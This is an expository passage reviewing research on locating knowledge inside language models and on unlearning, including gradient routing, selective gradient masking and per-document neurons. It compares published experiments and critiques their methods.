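To find out whether a method can locate storage, an experimenter needs to know the right answer in advance. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such cases by planting text in chosen weights. A feed-forward layer computes an activation h for each of its neurons and multiplies it by a vector v that belongs to that neuron, often called its value vector:

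layer output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

They picked 1 per cent of a model's value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorised one sentence about something that became well known in 2021, after its training data ended. They did this separately for 156 sentences, then had five methods pick out the neurons responsible. This is the share of the planted neurons that each method found when it could name 1 per cent of all neurons:

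| Method | GPT2-XL (%) | Pythia-2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly on or off (Hard Concrete) | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| Learned mask, graded (Slimming) | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Switching off one neuron at a time | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Switching off neurons one at a time directly measures the effect of removing each one, whereas an importance score only estimates that effect for weights. It still missed about nine in ten of the planted neurons. The learned masks did much better, probably because they switch off many neurons together and so can find groups that jointly hold the text. A more accurate diagonal score would therefore not solve the problem, since it would still treat each weight separately. Some of the missed neurons may also be ones the model never needed, so even a perfect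 method might not find them all.

A second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised in pretraining, so nobody knew the right location. In nearly every layer, Chang and colleagues switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons that a method linked to one passage. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the neurons chosen by the better of two learned masks lowered accuracy on that passage by 57.7 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 0.2. The chosen neurons are thus important for the passage but not specific to it, because switching them off also lowered accuracy on the other memorised passages by 14.7 points. With neurons chosen by integrated gradients, accuracy fell by 32.3 points on the passage and 4.9 points on the others.

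Removing one mailing address from GPT2-XL also damaged other addresses, and removing a quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible damaged other such quotations. The experiment can't show whether the method was too imprecise to separate related passages or the model really uses the same neurons for them. It did show that memorised text is spread across layers, because removing the same total number of neurons from a single layer usually erased less of it.

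### Unlearning in the right place and in a random one

Existing methods for locating knowledge in a model are imperfect, so a perfect one might still make unlearning much better. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods and then simulated a perfect one. The model had to forget 10 per cent of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and keep the rest.

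A model can appear to forget more just by getting worse at everything, so Lee and colleagues measured both forgetting and retention. They used extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Good unlearning lowers extraction strength on the facts to forget and keeps it high on the others. They blended the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve. A second measure, forget quality, compares models at the point where general usefulness has fallen to 95 per cent of its starting value.

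They trained the 10 per cent of value vectors that each method ranked highest, or a random 10 per cent. Higher is better in every column, and forget quality started at about −20 for LLaMA and −21 for OLMo:

| Vectors trained | LLaMA-3.1-8B: area | Forget quality | OLMo-2-7B: area | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
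| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection won every comparison. WAGLE's score is the closest of these to the ones used in selective fine-tuning. For a weight w with gradient g on the facts to forget and r on the facts to keep, it is

gw − gr/γ

where γ is the average diagonal entry of the Hessian on the facts to keep. The first term is the familiar product of weight and gradient. The second adjusts for interference with the other facts, but since γ is one number for the whole model, the score does not reflect differences in curvature between weights.

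The rankings do seem to have found vectors with more influence on the answers. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until each version had forgotten almost everything, and the random vectors needed a rate six times that of the vectors chosen by WAGLE or by activations. Using the chosen vectors made forgetting faster but not more selective.

These may have been poor localisation methods. The activation-based one came last among the real methods in the planted-text test above, and neither learned mask was included. WAGLE also normally scores individual weights, not whole vectors. When Lee and colleagues ran it on individual weights, training its top 80 per cent gave an area of 0.532, compared with 0.536 for a random 80 per cent. That is a weak test, because any two selections of that size share at least three quarters of their weights.

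The controlled experiment removes the doubt about search methods:

1. Fine-tune the model on the facts to keep. This model has never seen the others, so it is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and train only those on the facts to forget.
3. Unlearn those facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

The experiment used four unlearning objectives. WGA directly lowers the probability of the old answer, NPO lowers it relative to the model before unlearning, and DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know". RMU pushes the activations for these questions in a fixed random direction. These are the areas, averaged over five random seeds:

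| Objective | LLaMA: known location | LLaMA: elsewhere | OLMo: known location | OLMo: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the location gave the better result in four of the eight comparisons, as expected by chance, and no difference was close to statistical significance. The areas varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between seeds, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but not a large one. A test on invented personal records gave 0.482 for the known location and 0.473 elsewhere, a difference also well within the noise.

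Lee and colleagues then considered whether the objectives were too indirect because they mostly act on the final answer, so they trained the vectors to reproduce the ideal model's feed-forward outputs at every layer instead. The other region could match those outputs about as well as the region that held the facts. They conclude that effective unlearning does not require changing any particular set of weights.

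### Why removal has no unique site

This is less surprising given the size of the regions. Ten per cent of LLaMA's value vectors contain about 188 million adjustable numbers, and the data consist of only 4,000 questions, so many different changes to those numbers could produce the desired answers to all of them.

But a model that gives the right answers to a fixed list of questions has not necessarily lost the fact. Suppose the model's score for a fact is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, where the x values depend on the prompt. Fine-tuning has raised w₁ from 0 to 1 and left the other two weights at 0. One developer removes the fact by returning w₁ to 0. Another leaves w₁ at 1 and changes w₂ to −2 and w₃ to 2.

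| Prompt | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Score before removal | w₁ returned to 0 | w₂ and w₃ changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A question the model should still answer as before | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The original fact as multiple choice | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An unrelated prompt that nobody tested | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first two prompts cannot distinguish the edits. The multiple-choice question shows that the second edit cancelled the fact for only one form of the question, and the last prompt shows a side effect.

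The area that Lee and colleagues measured covers only the first two kinds of prompt. When they unlearned in the other region, every change that training had made to the original region remained. They did not run a relearning test, which might have shown whether the facts came back more easily in that case.

In their setup, knowing the location also makes it possible to undo the fine-tuning exactly. As with any fine-tuning confined to known vectors, restoring those vectors to their old values would recover the earlier model, which is the ideal result here. Training the located vectors to forget did not find that solution.

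### Aiming at the stage that looks up the fact

Knowing the location has helped most in more demanding tests. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides factual recall into two stages. In early feed-forward layers, the model looks up a property of the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and adds it to the subject's representation. Later layers extract the property and turn it into an answer. Tracing methods that measure effects on the output tend to select the extraction stage, so an edit at the location they find may block one route to the answer but leave the fact available through others.

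To find the lookup stage, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from a layer's activations. They chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8 in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A dataset of more varied facts had too many possible answers for probes, so for that dataset they looked for feed-forward layers that supplied information to the extraction stage.

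In one experiment, they trained the models to forget that any basketball player plays basketball, then asked about the players in the original format and as multiple choice. Lower is better in the first two columns:

| Part trained | Original question (%) | Multiple choice (%) | General knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Found by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
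| Found by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

The edit guided by attribution patching, a faster approximation to causal tracing, looked perfect on the original question but failed on the other format. Training the lookup layers worked in both formats. However, if the multiple-choice questions offered the same four sports as the paper's other tests, guessing would score 25 per cent, so training the whole model or all its feed-forward layers removed about as much of the knowledge as anyone would need. The random arm is uninformative because its training failed to remove the knowledge even on the original question. In the editing experiments, at least, that arm used the learning rate tuned for causal tracing.

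The case for the lookup layers is stronger when the model has to learn a replacement. Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with random ones. All the methods did about equally well in the original format, but on multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in the traced parts or throughout.

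They also ran a relearning test, retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. The model recovered up to 63 per cent of the untrained answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. In an appendix, they report that whole-model training and random selections were competitive with the lookup layers. This suggests the gap arose more because causal tracing picked an especially poor place to edit than because the lookup layers were uniquely good. With the more varied facts, no edited model recovered more than 7 per cent, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

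Editing the lookup layers also left less trace of the old sport for probes to detect, though several baselines did about as well in one of the three models. This evidence is partly circular, because probe accuracy had determined which layers to edit.

### Vectors that represent a concept

Work on single value vectors also distinguishes blocking an answer from erasing the knowledge behind it. Researchers can convert a value vector into scores for every word in the vocabulary, the same way the model converts its final activations into predictions. If the top-scoring words all concern one subject, the vector probably represents that subject. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method to build ConceptVectors, a benchmark of hundreds of concepts and their vectors in two open models.

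Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, even though they stopped the models from producing the information. When Hong and colleagues disabled the vectors directly, the models lost the associated knowledge and became less vulnerable to prompts designed to extract it. Knowing the location helped both to remove the knowledge and to show that other methods had left it in place.

The benchmark selects concepts that have a clear vector with little influence on anything else, so it can't be used to measure how much of a model's knowledge is organised this way. A chosen vector also may not contain everything the model knows about its concept, so erasing it is better understood as a minimum requirement for removing that knowledge than as proof of removal. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues split feed-forward vectors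 into separate features and erase only those linked to the target concept.

Knowledge can survive unlearning in classifiers too. According to *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), simple probes on the internal features of unlearned models recovered almost the original accuracy. Changing only the final classification step could make a model appear to have forgotten.

### Forgetting people in image-and-text models

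In August 2026, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, reported that the choice of layers makes a large difference when removing information about people. They fine-tuned models that accept images and text on invented profiles, so that a model could say where the person in a photograph lived. Then they used three methods to look for the source of that ability:

- Causal tracing, with another person's photograph in place of the noise, pointed to feed-forward layers in the early to middle part of the language model.
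- Grafting the fine-tuned feed-forward weights alone restored 79 per cent of what grafting both feed-forward and attention weights restored. Attention weights alone restored 58 per cent, so the two partly duplicate each other.
- The squared gradients for identity questions and for questions about visible details, such as hair colour, overlapped least in the feed-forward layers.

They ranked the feed-forward layers by tracing effect and trained the top quarter to forget 5 per cent of the people. To test the ranking, they used the same objective on other parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

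| Part trained | Correct about people to forget (%) | Correct about other people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Top-ranked feed-forward layers | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Middle-ranked | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Bottom-ranked | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers near their tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| All layers | 60.0 | 73.5 |

Training only the top-ranked layers removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved more of the rest than training the middle-ranked layers or the whole model. The attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but training them removed little, which fits the view that tracing alone does not show where knowledge is stored.

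The rows for random and bottom-ranked layers are harder to interpret. Those models lost nearly everything, including what they should have kept, so training probably went too far. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have given a reasonable balance between forgetting and retention. Ko and colleagues plot the whole course of forgetting for different unlearning methods, but not for different choices of layer. Each result also comes from a single run. They excluded the first two layers from the top-ranked set but don't say whether they did the same for the comparison sets. This could matter a great deal, because Chang and colleagues found that disturbing a layer near the bottom of GPT2-XL damaged all its memorised text.

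In the full method, adding a loss that preserves the model's answers about visible details lowered accuracy on the people to forget to 36.0 per cent. After retraining on some of the forgotten people, this version regained an average of 2.3 points on the rest, compared with 8.7 for training all layers with the forgetting objective alone. The two versions differ in both the layers trained and the loss, so the comparison can't show that the location made the knowledge harder to recover.

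The layers that tracing finds are also not specific to one person. When Ko and colleagues repeated the tracing on four other groups of 25 people, three groups gave the same seven layers and the fourth differed by one layer. Tracing found layers that handle identity in general, so the forgetting objective had to determine whose information was removed.

### What separates the outcomes

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the size of the units being chosen. Guo and colleagues and Ko and colleagues chose between whole layers or large components. Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of value vectors, each drawn from the whole model, so both sets had about a tenth of the vectors in every layer. Their controlled experiment therefore could not have detected an advantage from editing the right layers. They tested whether it matters which vectors are chosen within the layers,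 and found that it does not. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal to an edit, but that tracing a particular fact does not help to choose the layer.

However, a layer may be good to edit because it is early enough for the change to reach every later computation, or because it matters less to other abilities, even if the fact is not stored there. Evidence about single concept vectors bears more directly on where knowledge is stored, but the concepts studied were chosen because they were easy to locate.

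Whether localisation helps also depends on the method used. Tracing effects on the output worked poorly for both Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. The more successful approaches added evidence about what a component computes or what its weights contain. Ko and colleagues did use tracing to rank layers, but only within the feed-forward layers, which the grafting and gradient tests had also favoured.

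The results also disagree partly because the tests differ. Guo and colleagues found little difference between most locations when the question kept its original form, much as Lee and colleagues did. Location began to matter when Guo and colleagues changed the format. The relearning evidence is weaker, since only Guo and colleagues compared locations this way, and random selections did nearly as well as the lookup layers. Repeating Lee and colleagues' controlled experiment with new question formats and a relearning test would show whether unlearning elsewhere removes a fact or only cancels it.

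### From facts to fine-tuned behaviours

These studies concern facts, concepts and memorised text, and none tried to remove a habit of refusing, a writing style or a way of reasoning. A model can retrieve a fact when the fact's subject appears, but a politer tone applies to almost any prompt, so it may have no comparable retrieval stage to target. Hase and colleagues caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

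The negative result about exact weights probably carries over best. In the controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues taught the model its facts by fine-tuning a random sub-network, which is selective fine-tuning with a random update mask. Even knowing exactly which weights had changed did not help later training remove those facts. A behaviour that draws on many abilities in the frozen weights would offer at least as many places to suppress it.

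The positive results are harder to extend to removing a dangerous ability. If fine-tuning has only added a trigger, as in the earlier example of answering in French, removing the trigger can restore the original model, but it leaves the underlying ability intact.

Relearning tests are also harder to interpret when the edited behaviour follows a single rule. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, retraining on half the players restored the right answer for all the others, whichever part of the model they had edited, because the model only had to relearn one rule. Many fine-tuned behaviours are rules of this kind, so their return after brief retraining doesn't prove that they were still in the weights. A better test also trains a model that never had the behaviour on the same examples. If the unlearned model acquires the behaviour much faster, some of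 what it had learned was probably still there.

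## Training that fixes the location in advance

Developers can decide during training which weights each piece of data may change, instead of searching the trained model for the weights that hold a behaviour. Lee and colleagues did this to create a known target for their unlearning experiment. Other researchers do it so they can later remove what the model learned from certain data, usually by setting the chosen weights to zero.

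### Gradient routing

An update mask normally stays the same for every training example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) made the mask depend on the example's label, so that a text about viruses might update only one small region of the network.

Training computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. The gradient at a node v is a sum over the nodes u that v feeds into, and gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α that depends on the example:

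gradient at v = sum over u of α × (gradient at u) × (rate at which u changes with v)

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along its path, so weights that affect the loss only through that path get no update from the example. The forward pass does not change, so the whole network still contributes to each prediction.

In the simplest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 passed only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. They then trained a second decoder on all ten digits but gave it only the last 16 numbers. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant.

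In a language model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the neurons failed the specificity test. A further 32 steps of training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. Even after the researchers retrained the model on two of the biology texts, its loss remained 0.18 above the original value on biology, compared with only 0.03 on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the result, so the neurons had come to hold more than those words.

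Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours in reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid towards either a wanted or an unwanted kind of square. The trainers could see which kind it had reached in only some episodes, and each of those episodes updated only the module assigned to that kind. When the trainers had labels for 5 per cent of squares, the "wanted" module alone did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels. The environment is tiny, but the experiment is unusual in assigning a location to a goal rather than to facts.

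### Why unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Routing has an advantage over deleting the unwanted data before training when some of that data has no label. Cloud and colleagues found that the model still tends to store what it learns from the unlabelled examples in the assigned region, an effect they call absorption.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the model knows a fact when a + b = 1, where the weight a is in the assigned region, b is outside it, and both start at 0. Labelled examples update only a, and unlabelled ones update both equally. If a share q of the examples has labels, b moves on average 1 − q times as far as a. Both stop when the sum reaches 1, so

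b = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

With 80 per cent of the examples labelled, b ends at 0.17, and deleting a removes 83 per cent of the fact. If the developers had deleted the labelled examples instead, the model could still have learned the whole fact from the remaining 20 per cent, given enough training. In a real network, the assigned region is much smaller than the rest, which should weaken absorption. But neurons the model already uses for a subject tend to receive larger gradients from similar examples, which should strengthen absorption.

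Cloud and colleagues tested absorption on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories had labels, routing the labelled ones to one region of the model and then deleting that region removed more of what the model had learned about forests than filtering did. A rival method gave the two kinds of story separate modules and ran only one module at a time. It removed nothing unless every story had a label, because the forest module was never used to predict the unlabelled stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

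### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant that reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Three kinds of data then get different treatment:

| Training data | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
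| Confidently labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All the others |
| Everything else | Whole network | All |

The rest of the network learns from the wanted data to work without the reserved weights, which the developers set to zero after training. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations, which also changes the gradients of weights in earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the full gradient and then discard the entries for the protected weights.

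To measure the effect of missing labels, they trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, so 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. On this measure, filtering always leaks all the text it misses, though it did give better English. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though the range is narrow.

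The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. Biology was the unwanted subject, and an automatic classifier labelled the articles. Shilov and colleagues report the results as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A good method has a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
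|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative penalties arise because filtering leaves more compute for the remaining topics. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less damage to related subjects than the stricter filter. Whether masking is better than filtering out biology alone depends on how much a developer would give up to remove the last few per cent of biology.

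Shilov and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU took 50 steps, the model trained without biology articles took 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models took 350 each. The masked model resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker overall. Compared with filtered models stopped early at a similar general loss, it took about as long as the one trained without biology articles, and its biology loss fell faster at first. Deletion may therefore have only hidden some of the knowledge.

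The most important qualification is that the model had learned biology poorly even before deletion. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85 per cent, meaning it had learned only as much as an ordinary model would with 15 per cent of the compute. Deletion then reduced that share from 15 per cent to 1 per cent. Much of the biology was therefore missing because the model had never learned it properly, not because it was deleted.

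A looser version reserved four times as many neurons and let biology text update some of the shared matrices. Its penalty on biology rose from 30 per cent before deletion to 88 per cent after. This version better demonstrates knowledge that a developer can switch off, although more of that knowledge remains after deletion.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The aim is to move a model's existing hazardous knowledge into new experts that developers can remove. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the original ones. The rationale is that the original copy of the knowledge will decay because training no longer reinforces it. If it decays only partly, the original experts will still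 hold some of it after developers remove the new ones.

### A location for every document

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, let the neurons assigned to different documents overlap, because reserving separate neurons for each subject would not work for millions of documents. Each feed-forward layer of their 1-billion-weight model contains 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. A random number generator, seeded with an article's title, picks 100 neurons from the pool for that article. With about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each neuron in the pool is assigned to about 75,000 of them, and two articles share on average 1.25 neurons per layer.

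The model tends to store a fact found in only one article in that article's neurons, because training on other articles changes those neurons less often than the shared ones. It stores facts found in many articles in the shared neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues ran the model with one article's neurons swapped for those of a similar article, it lost most of the facts unique to the first article but kept those found elsewhere. The result closely matched a model retrained without the first article.

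The removal also held up when the model was retrained on the removed text. After Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons assigned to the Harry Potter books, the model relearned the text about as slowly as a model that had never seen the books, whereas fine-tuning reversed unlearning by NPO within 10 steps. The design did not measurably reduce performance at this size. The model averaged 56.0 per cent on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model.

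### Personal details in random weights

In July 2026, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, released models in which invented personal details occupy known individual weights, so that researchers can check whether unlearning methods change the right ones. They built the models in five steps:

1. Divide 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address and a phone number, into six groups.
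2. Give each group its own random update mask, covering 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. All weights are eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.
3. Continue pretraining two open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens about the people. Text about a person updates only that group's weights, while ordinary text updates every weight.
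4. Train small LoRA adapters in the last two layers, using 150 of the people, so that the model learns to answer questions.
5. Keep the people whose details the model can recall, and assign three groups to be forgotten and three to be retained.

They then applied three existing unlearning methods. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward matrices in layers chosen using earlier causal tracing results. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, adjusts the weights by gradient descent without first looking for a location. For comparison, OracleGrad is given the true mask of the groups to be forgotten and may change only those weights. It raises the loss on the details to forget and lowers it on those to keep.

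The precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the true mask shows more sign of having been unlearned than one outside it. A score of 0.5 therefore means chance. Boglioni and colleagues measured those signs in several ways, such as how far a weight moved and whether it moved back towards its old value, and reported the most favourable result for each method. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

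| Method | Precision | Tokens still correct, details to forget (%) | Tokens still correct, details to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses, but it changed weights almost indiscriminately. The same was true for birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, and in the larger model. SimNPO's precision was between 0.512 and 0.516, and OracleGrad's was between 0.910 and 0.915. OracleGrad scores high by design, and its score may fall short of 1 because some of the permitted weights did not move. If 83 per cent of them moved, and ties count as half, the score would be 0.83 + 0.17/2, or 0.915.

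For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other people, then prompted them 200 times about each of the 100 people to be forgotten. OracleGrad leaked email addresses for the fewest people, SimNPO for more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex for many. On the numerical details, however, SimNPO resisted the test as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, despite a precision of 0.500. Precise unlearning may help prevent relearning, but it isn't always needed.

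OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their objectives as well as in the weights they update, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of knowing the location. Running OracleGrad with a wrong mask of the same size would separate the effect of the location from that of the objective. Lee and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found no benefit from the right location, but they didn't run a relearning test.

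The retention test was also lenient. The details to keep were always of a different type from those to forget, because some methods did badly when the types were the same. A model meant to forget certain email addresses could therefore stop giving out any email addresses and still get a perfect retention score.

Knowing the location may have prevented wider damage. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5 points. This difference, too, could come partly from the two methods' different training objectives.

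The researchers chose these weights without using importance scores. As with random masks in ordinary fine-tuning, the weights had no special connection to the knowledge before training, and the location became usable because the researchers had chosen and recorded it. Choosing whole neurons and attention heads at random allowed about as much memorisation as choosing single weights. Without the record, the weights would be hard to find. A classifier trained to recognise them from their values did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing).

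The number of weights mattered more than which ones they were. With masks of 1 or 2 per cent, neither model memorised enough to be useful, and even with 5 per cent, both memorised less than in unrestricted training. A smaller mask might be enough if a good importance score chose the weights, but this experiment did not test such a score.

Containment also applies only to the text about these people. Ordinary text updated the same weights, so setting them all to zero could damage general abilities. OracleGrad avoids this by retraining the weights instead.

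### Compressing a fine-tuned behaviour

Lin and colleagues fix the location after ordinary fine-tuning has already spread the behaviour through the model. They give a gate to each row and column of the weight delta (the change fine-tuning made to the weights), and keep an entry only if both its gates are open. Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning data below a set limit. It also adjusts the remaining entries, so the behaviour can move into them. All other weights return to their values before fine-tuning.

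They tested three behaviours on four chat models. Sparsity is the share of the mask that ends up closed.

| Behaviour | Sparsity | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to every request | 38–78% | 100% | 97.5–100% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% |
| Writing in Shakespearean style (score out of 5) | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 |

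The fixed answer and the refusals survived compression almost intact. Fine-tuning had raised the style score from close to zero, but the compressed models kept only 28 to 66 per cent of that gain, even though compression left more of the delta in place for style. Lin and colleagues suggest that style is spread more widely because it affects every sentence, whereas a refusal depends on recognising one kind of request. Even the sparsest result leaves about a sixth of the mask open, far more than the 0.01 per cent of weights that Panigrahi and colleagues needed for their grafts.

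The surviving changes are necessary "by construction" only for what fine-tuning added to the behaviour. Vicuna-7B already refused 76.5 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so the changes can be necessary only for the increase to 98 per cent measured after compression. The guarantee also applies only to the set of changes as a whole, not to each part, since two parts could duplicate each other.

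The set of surviving weights also doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning had put the behaviour. When Lin and colleagues adjusted the weights while learning the mask, they reached 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity they got from learning the mask alone, so the compression must have moved part of the behaviour into the surviving weights. Repeating the training with a random mask of the same sparsity would show whether the learned mask had found especially suitable weights.

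Compression can also undo some side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests lowered its MMLU score from 59.8 to 50.1. The compressed version scored 57.0 and still refused 97.5 per cent of harmful requests.

### Networks that are easier to take apart

Another approach limits how many connections a network has, and training determines where they go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

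They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit here is a set of nodes and the nonzero weights connecting them. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training text. Replacing the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average left performance on the task intact, so the circuits were sufficient. Doing the same to the nodes in the circuit badly damaged performance, so they were also necessary.

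It is less certain that a circuit's components are specific to its task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only 9, and the others may well serve different tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable function of their own, far more than in ordinary models, but that one weight can take part in many circuits.

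The circuits were simple enough that Gao and colleagues could use them to predict mistakes. One model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists.

Separating subjects inside a network may also help unlearning methods that don't use information about where knowledge is stored. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. More masking made the models' internal representations of biology and other subjects more distinct. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model, rather than deleting the reserved weights, and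 compared the damage to other subjects when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

Under two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. Under the third, it was 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping standard errors. Damage to subjects close to biology, such as medicine, also fell by a factor of about four under one of the first two methods, but showed no clear pattern under the other.

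Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than the separation between subjects. It probably also changed how much biology the models knew. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model had learned little biology before deletion, and the same may be true here. Raising the biology loss by 0.4 is a somewhat different task when the loss starts higher, even though the increase was measured from each model's own starting loss.

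### The costs

Before training, developers have to decide what they may later want to remove from the model. Absorption makes routing tolerant of missing labels, but routing still needs enough labelled examples to establish the region. Ghosal and colleagues do not have to judge which articles are harmful, but they can remove only units they defined in advance. Removing a subject scattered across thousands of articles would require dividing the data differently. This choice is easier in fine-tuning, because a developer usually knows which dataset is meant to teach which behaviour. But one dataset can teach several behaviours, and labelling the dataset does not separate them.

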